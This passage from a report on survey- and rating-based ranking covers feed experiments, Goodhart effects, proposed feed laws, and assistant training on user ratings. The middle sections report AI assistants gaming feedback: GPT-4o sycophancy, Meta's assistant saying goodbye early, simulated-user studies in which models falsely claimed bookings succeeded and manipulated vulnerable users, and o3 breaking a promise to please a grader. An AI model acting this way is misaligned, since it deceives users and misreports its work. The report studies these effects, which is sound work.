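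People with the filter were no more likely than others to say that their social media experience had changed, so a platform that relied on users to notice the problem would have missed it. The experiment also raises the possibility that a feed based on stated preferences could make people feel worse by removing posts they would reject one at a time, such as the angry political tweets that users in Milli's audit often said they didn't want. In the Warwick experiment, 48% of the toxic political posts on Facebook favoured the user's own side and only 11% clearly favoured the other. Milli's timeline kept attacks on the reader's opponents, so the problem might be smaller with a stated-preference feed than with the filter, but no one has tested this.

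A third experiment found that people enjoyed a less toxic feed more. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, researchers gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity," reduced the influence of extreme users and constant posters. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

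Descriptions of the diversified feed differ. The university says the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says it didn't moderate controversial content and only turned down overamplified accounts. If the second description is right, the feed could still include a friend's angry post, which the Warwick filter would have hidden. That might help explain why one group enjoyed the change and the other became lonelier, although a person can enjoy a feed and still be depressed.

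The experiment is also weak evidence that platforms could give up engagement ranking without reducing use. Its engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, whereas the large platforms' rankings clearly increase use. The researchers' version may have been much less effective than the rankings it imitated.

### Phones, creators and a missing experiment

Browser extensions let researchers change a feed without the company's permission, but they don't work in phone apps, where most people use social media. To join the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so they could still see the normal feeds up to 70% of the time. Stray and colleagues argue that this made the fall in polarisation look smaller than it would be if a platform adopted the rankings. The same reasoning applies to the worse experiences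 people reported.

The samples are unusual too. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week. The researchers didn't find that the new rankings made more people drop out, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But people who tolerate such software for months may not react like a typical teenager on a phone. The extension also didn't rerank most videos and photos without captions, so the results are weak evidence about feeds like TikTok's.

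As in the platforms' own experiments, creators kept tailoring their posts to the normal rankings. Politicians and publishers might write calmer posts if a platform gave everyone one of the less toxic feeds, but with a feed based on stated preferences they might instead learn to flatter their own side.

Of the experiments in which people read what the new ranking chose, only Khambatta's used predictions of their own answers, and each person got a single article. Companies have run live tests of survey-based ranking, but mostly for a few days or weeks and without measuring users' mental health. Outside researchers could run a longer test on Bluesky, which allows custom feeds. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are already building open-source recommendation software for it. Researchers could rank a feed by predicted answers for six months and measure whether people who get more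 of what they say they want also become less lonely.

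## What happens to a survey measure once it is optimised

A survey measure may track what users value while a platform uses it only to check the feed, but become less reliable once the platform ranks by it. Ranking selects the videos with the highest predicted survey scores, including many that the prediction model overrates. It also gives creators a reason to learn what raises those predictions, as they once learned what attracted clicks on YouTube.

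*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect. Regressional and extremal effects can occur whenever someone selects by an imperfect measure. Causal effects come from the platform's own interventions, and adversarial effects come from other people with their own goals.

### Selecting the model's mistakes

The regressional effect is unavoidable because every predicted answer contains both information and error. The highest predictions therefore tend to contain unusually large errors in the video's favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which seldom picks the best player even though height helps.

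If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, then

expected answer = r × prediction

with both measured in standard deviations above average. One platform, as mentioned earlier, reported an r of about 0.2. The top 1% of items by prediction are on average 2.67 standard deviations high, so their actual answers should be only 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations high. On a five-point scale with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, they would score about 4.0. Being ten times as selective adds little. The top 0.1% have predictions 3.37 standard deviations high, but their expected answers are only 0.67 high.

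Survey answers are themselves a proxy for how much a video benefits the viewer. The true correlation between the two is unknown, but if it were 0.5, and the predictions contained no other information about benefit, the top 1% of videos by predicted answer would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 2.67 = 0.27 standard deviations more beneficial than average.

That is still an improvement, so the regressional effect alone makes a measure disappointing rather than harmful. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest type to beat, because a platform can discount predictions that it knows to be unreliable. An equal discount wouldn't change the order of the feed, but less reliable predictions need a larger one. If the model's correlation is 0.3 for cat videos and 0.1 for politics, a cat video with a prediction of 2 should rank above a political video with a prediction of 3, because their expected answers are 0.6 and 0.3.

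The same effect occurs when a team chooses between versions of a feed. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, uses the statisticians' name for it, the winner's curse. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that make no difference, and each result has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will appear to raise the share of satisfied answers by about 0.9 points. To avoid this, the team can pick the winner using one part of the data and measure its effect using the rest.

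### When old patterns stop holding

These calculations assume that huge errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome can be much worse if they aren't. When extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the true value of the highest-scoring items falls as their scores rise. For example, suppose a model greatly overrates one video in 200. Among 10,000 candidates, that is only 50 videos, which would barely affect the model's average accuracy but would fill half of the top 100 if they all reached it.

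An extremal effect occurs when selection changes the feed so much that the relationship the model learned no longer holds. Suppose viewers gave high ratings to woodworking videos when one appeared among fifty other clips. The model learns that woodworking satisfies them, and the new ranking shows them thirty such videos in a row. Nobody has ever rated the thirtieth, so the model extrapolates from ratings of videos shown in a more varied feed. A platform can estimate the regressional effect in advance from the correlation, but it can't predict the extremal effect from the old data.

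### Platforms and creators change what the measure means

Causal effects arise when a platform acts on something that is correlated with good answers but doesn't cause them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from chatbots. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that predicts ratings may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained to score well on that model will write longer answers that are no better.

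People who comment on a video in a feed may be more likely to rate it highly, so a model that predicts satisfaction will predict a higher rating when a comment is likely. If designers then make the comment box open automatically, more people will comment and predicted satisfaction will rise, even though nobody enjoys the videos more. A company could also raise the actual survey ratings without improving anything, for instance by surveying only people who finish a video.

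Adversarial effects come from people who change their behaviour in response to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed the snakes. If creators learned that Kuaishou shows its survey question after seven seconds or halfway through a video, they could put their best joke just before the question appears. A channel offering investment tips could promise easy profits, since viewers would rate the video long before they lost any money.

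Creators can also adapt in ways that help, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks journalists and politicians might. A survey measure will encourage useful videos if they are the easiest way to get favourable answers, and flattery or false promises if those are easier.

### Why surveys may be harder to game than clicks

A creator can ask fans to like a video, but can't usefully ask them to answer a survey that most of them will never see. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues say that users often report or block content to push it down in other people's feeds. Some platforms now cap the influence of these actions or give users trust scores.

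A survey also prompts people to stop and judge, so their answers can express the preferences of the reflective self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. This advantage is smaller when the question appears over a video that is still playing.

Random sampling gives some protection against bots. If a platform asks its question after 0.5% of views, as Kuaishou does, a creator would need about 200,000 fake views for bots to be asked 1,000 questions. But bots can answer every question, while people answer about 2%. A million genuine views would lead to 5,000 questions and 100 answers, so the bots would supply 17% of the views and 91% of the answers. Weighting by response rate would correct this excess if the platform recognised the bots as unusually keen respondents. Each bot answer would count once and each genuine answer 50 times, which would reduce the bots' share of the weighted answers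 to 17%, the same as their share of views. The platform would still have to detect the fake views.

These protections apply to real survey answers, but a ranking mostly uses predicted ones. Meta's UTIS model, for example, predicts answers partly from expected likes, shares and watch time. A creator who learns to inflate those signals could raise a video's predicted answer without misleading any survey respondents. New survey answers would eventually correct the model, but only if enough of them were about similar videos.

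### Changing the viewer's preferences

A recommender can also get better survey answers by changing what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simulated users whose preferences drift towards what they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain preferences were more predictable, which made them easier to engage.

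The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement with the next choice, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten choices. They also trained a version of the second recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. They scored users' choices by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

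| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by users' preferences at the time, but only because it had changed those preferences. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% and greatly improved both other scores.

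The simulation defines engagement as how well an item fits the user's current preferences, which is roughly what a satisfaction question measures. It included no surveys, but a survey of these users would probably have favoured the recommender that changed them most.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation, and they note that nobody has measured how often it happens in practice. It is also hard to say which shifts in preferences are bad. A recommendation that led someone to love jazz would count as a failure by that person's original preferences, and the researchers don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

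### Which effects have appeared in practice

Only the regressional effect is well established for survey measures, because it follows from the weak correlation between predicted and actual answers. Extremal, causal and adversarial effects are still predictions. An extremal effect is plausible, since platforms already find that the same model works better on some subjects than others. Preference shifts like those Carroll describes have appeared only in simulations.

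Adversarial effects are well documented for other measures, including clicks and Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", whose point values were partly based on a survey. The closest case involving users' ratings is a chatbot update. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then withdrew it in 2025 because it flattered users.

Live tests of survey-based ranking have been more encouraging, with better actual survey answers and fewer dislikes or complaints. But most of the tests lasted between a week and a little over a month, and creators had little reason to adapt to a ranking that only some users received. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary calls the use of surveys in recommendations "far from pervasive", so creators may have had little reason to adapt since then either.

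### Ways to keep the measure honest

The most direct check is to keep surveying random users and compare their answers with the predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of views will satisfy people, and the survey result is 69%. After the platform starts ranking by the predictions, they rise to 80%, but the survey result rises only to 72%. Satisfaction has improved by three points instead of the predicted ten. With 10,000 answers, chance would move the survey result by less than one point either way, though nonresponse could still bias it.

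Collecting new answers to the same question can't reveal a flaw in the question. A platform that trains its model on "worth your time" could therefore keep another question out of training, such as whether people regret the session the next day. Facebook's 2022 model of dislikes shows how this can help. It learned from negative feedback such as hiding posts, yet it also improved survey answers about whether posts helped people understand political issues (by 3.9%) and led to useful political discussions (by 4.3%). Those gains are hard to explain as the model exploiting the survey. The extra question would become a weaker check if teams kept using it to decide what to launch, because they would then be optimising for it too.

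Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. A false investment tip may do well in a survey but badly with expert raters, while a misleading thumbnail may attract clicks but get poor survey answers. Two satisfaction questions asked straight after a video would both miss its later consequences.

A platform can also limit how much any one measure counts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper about general-purpose AI, argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimisation starts to do harm, so developers should limit it on principle. The Retentive Relevance score has a mild limit of this kind, because its boost is the same for every video above the threshold. Once a video passes the threshold, its creator gains nothing from raising the prediction further, but an excellent video also gets no extra reward.

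Detecting slow damage requires long holdouts. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary, most platforms don't run any that last longer than a business quarter, and small platforms may not have enough users to spare. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends holdouts of at least 12 months, with a new group each year. It also warns that a company could rig the comparison by no longer retraining the models that serve the holdout group. That group's feed would then deteriorate, making the new feed look better than it is. The report therefore recommends that independent auditors examine both feeds and who is in each group.

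### Proposals to require long-term value

*Better Feeds*, written by a 16-member group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute assembled from universities, industry and civil society, proposes that platforms offer at least one feed optimised for users' "deliberative, forward-looking" preferences or aspirations, and make it the default for minors. Each platform could choose how to measure these, but would have to rely on what users say they want, or on predictions of it. Platforms would publish these measures and the ones they use to judge their product teams. The group also wants auditors to check the team measures, since a company could easily publish one set and reward staff according to another.

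The group also recommends surveys by outsiders, which need no data from the platform and whose wording the platform can't choose to suit itself. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online. In a 2024 Harris Poll that the group cites, almost half of Generation Z reportedly wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, while far fewer wished this of YouTube or Netflix. But wishing that TikTok didn't exist is different from regretting an evening spent on it.

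In November 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute turned the proposals into draft legislation, the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). The bill goes further than the report's guidance for the United States because it would make a long-term value feed the default for adults as well. It would also require year-long holdouts, annual publication of the results and independent audits, and would let users claim at least $5,000 per violation.

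The bill's main weakness is that it requires platforms to "maximize one or more long-term user value metrics" but lets them choose the metrics, which risks Goodhart effects. A platform could choose "worth your time", which sets a low bar, or argue that the Retentive Relevance question about returning for similar posts captures a forward-looking preference. Platforms must publish holdout results only for the metrics they chose, so the public might see a poor metric rise every year. *Better Feeds* had proposed retention, user surveys and measures of harm as a minimum. Adding that list to the bill, together with an outside survey, would make the bill much harder to game.

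No state appears to have enacted the bill's central requirement. Illinois senator Sue Rezin introduced the bill in February 2026 as the *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), and it was still in committee in March. Minnesota lawmakers introduced versions in both chambers, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) lists no vote on the Senate version that spring, and the session ended on 18 May. An Alabama bill covers disclosure and user controls but omits the long-term value default and the holdouts, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026).

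Minnesota passed a disclosure law in 2024, before *Better Feeds* came out. The 2025 version, Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires platforms to explain how they assess users' expressed preferences and how much weight these get in ranking. Time spent, comments and reshares don't count as expressed preferences. Platforms must also publish the results of experiments on 1,000 or more users, including effects on how much people view content they consider low quality. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued on 1 July 2025, the day the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the right to free speech because it "weaponizes transparency to compel speech", according to MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025).

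In September 2026, California instead banned personalised recommendation feeds and autoplay for under-16s (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). A ban spares the state from defining long-term value or auditing anyone's measure of it, but it prevents platforms from personalising a 15-year-old's feed by what that teenager says is worthwhile.

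## Thumbs-up ratings as a training signal for AI assistants

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each reply. Like answers to the question Kuaishou shows over a playing video, these ratings are immediate. Video platforms use such answers to choose among videos that other people made, while the developer of an assistant can use them to change what the assistant writes.

### How ratings reach an assistant

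An assistant starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. After that, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

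One common signal comes from paid raters, who compare two replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, that fits the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives replies A and B equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%. Raters judge only some replies, and the reward model estimates how they would judge the rest, just as a feed's model predicts survey answers. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), models trained this way wrote better summaries than models ten times their size that had learned only from examples. By January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company had made models trained with human feedback the default for its business customers and developers.

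Users rate one reply at a time, so their ratings don't fit the formula for pairs of replies. A company can instead train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, or use a training method that accepts separate good and bad examples. Users' ratings are free, and they come from people who know what they wanted from the conversation. Paid raters follow a company's guidelines and may have different priorities from ordinary users.

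A feed ranks existing videos, so if none of the candidates would please Juan, it can only pick the least bad one. An assistant writes the reply that Juan will rate, and it can tailor that reply to him using what he has written in this conversation or, if the product has a memory, in earlier ones. A YouTube creator who wants better survey answers has to please thousands of strangers with the same video, but an assistant can give a nervous user and a confident one different replies to the same question.

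### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. It was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy or their own good. It also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

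OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, a few days later, said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. These included fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

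An invented example shows how a useful extra signal can do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan:

| Reply | Main signal | Predicted thumbs-up | Total, thumbs weight 0 | Total, thumbs weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Once the weight on thumbs-up ratings exceeds 0.25, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main signal is unchanged and still favours the candid one.

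The ratings are a likely cause of the sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares versions trained with and without the new signal. The accounts also differ slightly, with the first describing thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to shape its models and the second describing them as an addition in this update.

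The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the launch process. The update also did well in a small A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies, and patterns of use. Since the company had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, good ratings in the test were poor evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

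Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results, which showed that users liked the update, and launched it. The company later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early and to announce even small updates. By 2 May it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. The most relevant promise here is in its first account. OpenAI said there that it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", without explaining how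 it would measure that.

### Hearts at Meta

Meta ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the company's assistant that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted heart reactions. Users of Meta AI can press on a reply to leave a heart, but they do so for only about one reply in 1,000. To predict hearts, the team trained a reward model on a million examples, increasing the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had the same weights in all three versions.

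Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

(The numbers of hearts are calculated from the baseline rate and the reported increases.) The first increase, 9.7%, has a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. The true range may be wider, because this one treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

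People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Training on these ratings made the assistant say goodbye more often, even when the user hadn't finished the conversation. In one example, a user says hello, and the assistant replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. This is a causal Goodhart effect, like the comment box that opens automatically, because an early goodbye doesn't make the conversation any better.

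Otherwise, the main change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone is most likely to matter to users and it is hard to tell whether a reply did them any good. The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety model to counteract the problem.

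### What training on simulated users produced

Meta's assistant responded to what pleased users on average. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training on ratings could also teach an assistant to treat some users differently. As in the study Micah Carroll led on recommenders that shift people's preferences, the users were simulated. Here, other language models wrote the users' messages and gave the ratings.

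The researchers mostly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round the model talked to simulated users, the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and the new version went into the next round. They used four situations:

- In **therapy talk**, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rated the assistant highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
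- In **booking**, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In **advice on an action**, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- In **political questions**, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

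Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is not very surprising when every simulated user rewards it, and the researchers call the advice scenario unrealistic. So they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users gave good ratings to sound advice and only a few could be won over by harmful replies. Even when these few were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that those users were gullible.

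Ordinary checks could easily miss behaviour this selective. If 2% of conversations are harmful, an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98¹⁰⁰). The model trained with 2% of such users also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced harmful replies in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured. Using a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but none of the four versions worked well in every scenario. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to discourage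 people from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would eventually notice a missing ticket, but they might never realise that the assistant had talked them out of a trip rather than report an error.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it. It doesn't show how many real users would, and nobody has repeated it with real people. The booking scenario is probably the most realistic, because anyone might give a thumbs-up to a confirmation they can't check.

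*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides related evidence from a real training run, although it doesn't involve users' ratings. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.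 In coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users.

The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training but follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. If so, the o3 results may be weak evidence of how an assistant behaves when someone asks for advice about a quarrel.

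### Advice that people like and that leaves them less willing to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of conversation with real people. (Myra Cheng, the lead author, is not the Cheng who studied problematic use at Facebook.) They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community had decided that the poster did. Eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

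The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either sided with them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified, and for the other half as unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on seven-point scales:

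| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. It was 28%, 21% and 10% lower with flattering advice. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also had more trust in the flattering source's ability and honesty.

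So a company that compared these two versions in an A/B test would probably choose the flattering one, whether it measured ratings, trust or people's intention to return. Asking users about objectivity might not change that. According to a 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants described the flattering and the disapproving model as objective or fair about equally often. Participants rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

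The study has no neutral adviser because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. It therefore compares an adviser that always agrees with one that always disapproves, and some of the effects may come from the disapproval. This matters most for the real conflicts, where nobody knows who was in the right. A participant whose flatmate had treated them badly may have had nothing to apologise for, but the disapproving model would still have blamed them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery misled people, if one accepts the forum's verdict. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, and ratings given after people had spoken to the other person in the conflict might have been different.

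The problem also predates the withdrawn update. According to the preprint, the flattering replies in the imagined conflicts came from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, five months earlier. Users' ratings of real conversations that may weaken their judgement raise the same concern and are discussed later. When the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026, none of the companies whose models it covered commented on it directly, according to Fortune (2026).

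### What immediate ratings are good for

OpenAI still described the ratings as often useful after the GPT-4o episode, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users know at once if code doesn't run or a reply is in the wrong language, and no panel of paid raters could check as many conversations. Ratings are least reliable when the user can't see the result yet, as with the failed booking, or when the honest answer is unwelcome.

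Ratings also help companies compare models before release. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score the replies of ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts those versions had produced in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of the ten to earn hearts, and the goodbyes show that a model trained to raise the score can do so without giving better replies. The team recommends using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone.

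Hearts and thumbs also correlate with whether people keep using the assistant. Among new users of Meta AI, a share of hearts that was 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A similar increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who arrive enthusiastic may both leave more hearts and stay longer. Cheng's participants were also more willing to return to the adviser that flattered them, so retention can't serve as an independent check on the ratings.

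A company that trains on ratings can limit the damage by giving them a low weight. Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 earned more hearts, lost only a little helpfulness and didn't repeat its goodbyes the way the version with a higher weight did. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter future rule that counts hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. In the business plan example, a minimum of 0.75 on the main signal would rule out the flattering reply no matter how many users liked it.

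That rule works only if the main signal doesn't itself reward flattery. An earlier Anthropic paper, cited by Fortune, found that sycophancy is a "general behavior of AI assistants", probably in part because people comparing replies prefer sycophantic ones. If the paid raters share that preference, the flattering reply might score 0.85 on the main signal and pass the test. A developer would then need a separate measure of sycophancy, such as how often the assistant sides with people others have judged to be in the wrong.

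## How conversations are classified without people reading them

Few users rate an assistant's replies or answer surveys, but every conversation leaves a transcript, which often shows how the conversation went. A user may write "that fixed it, thank you" or ask the same question for the fourth time. Some mention that they haven't slept for a week, or that they now talk to the assistant instead of their friends. A conversation classifier, a model that labels chats for a property such as distress, dependence or relief, could cover nearly every user.

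The sentences that reveal distress are also the ones people would least like a stranger to read. A message about not sleeping may mention a husband, an employer and an illness. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, notes that having staff read chats on a large scale is also repetitive and can be distressing, and that no team could keep up with millions of messages a day. Anthropic and its competitors therefore have language models read the chats and give analysts only labels, totals or summaries.

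### Clio's pipeline

Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, looks for patterns without a list of topics to start from. It works in six steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to write at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. It can also answer with a number, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the chat is.
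2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few chats or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each remaining cluster, plus 50 from just outside it for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
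5. A model checks each description for privacy on a scale from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (nothing identifying). Clio removes clusters that score below 3, the score for details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.
6. Clio groups the clusters under broader headings, so that analysts can start with a few dozen and look more closely where they want to.

Suppose a woman writes that her husband Tom has lost his job at a factory in Leeds and she can't stop crying. The summary might say that the user asked for help coping with a partner's job loss, and the cluster might be called "Seek support after redundancy in the family". Both leave out Tom's name and the city, but they also leave out her crying, so analysts who wanted to count distress would have to ask about it separately in the first step.

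To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The synthetic chats were probably tidier than real ones, and Claude models both wrote and sorted them. Staff also read 200 real chats, half of which safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The model's concern scores correlated at 0.84 with the staff's scores. That is encouraging for measuring something as vague as distress, although "concerning" here covered anything potentially harmful, including threats of violence.

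To test privacy protection, Anthropic tracked 5,000 chats through the pipeline. Private information appeared in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A model like the one in step 5 made these measurements. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but a kind of leak it didn't recognise would pass the check and also be missing from the results.

Clio is cheap to run, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 chats. Nearly all of that goes to the first step, in which a model reads every chat. Its bigger drawback is that it loses detail. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare but serious cases, because it reports only patterns that many chats share. It also can't show what people did after the conversation.

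### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages into predefined categories. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. After a tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, five classifiers labelled each message, for instance by topic or by whether it was for work, and the researchers saw only these labels. The most detailed classifier had 333 categories. The classifiers also read up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear without context.

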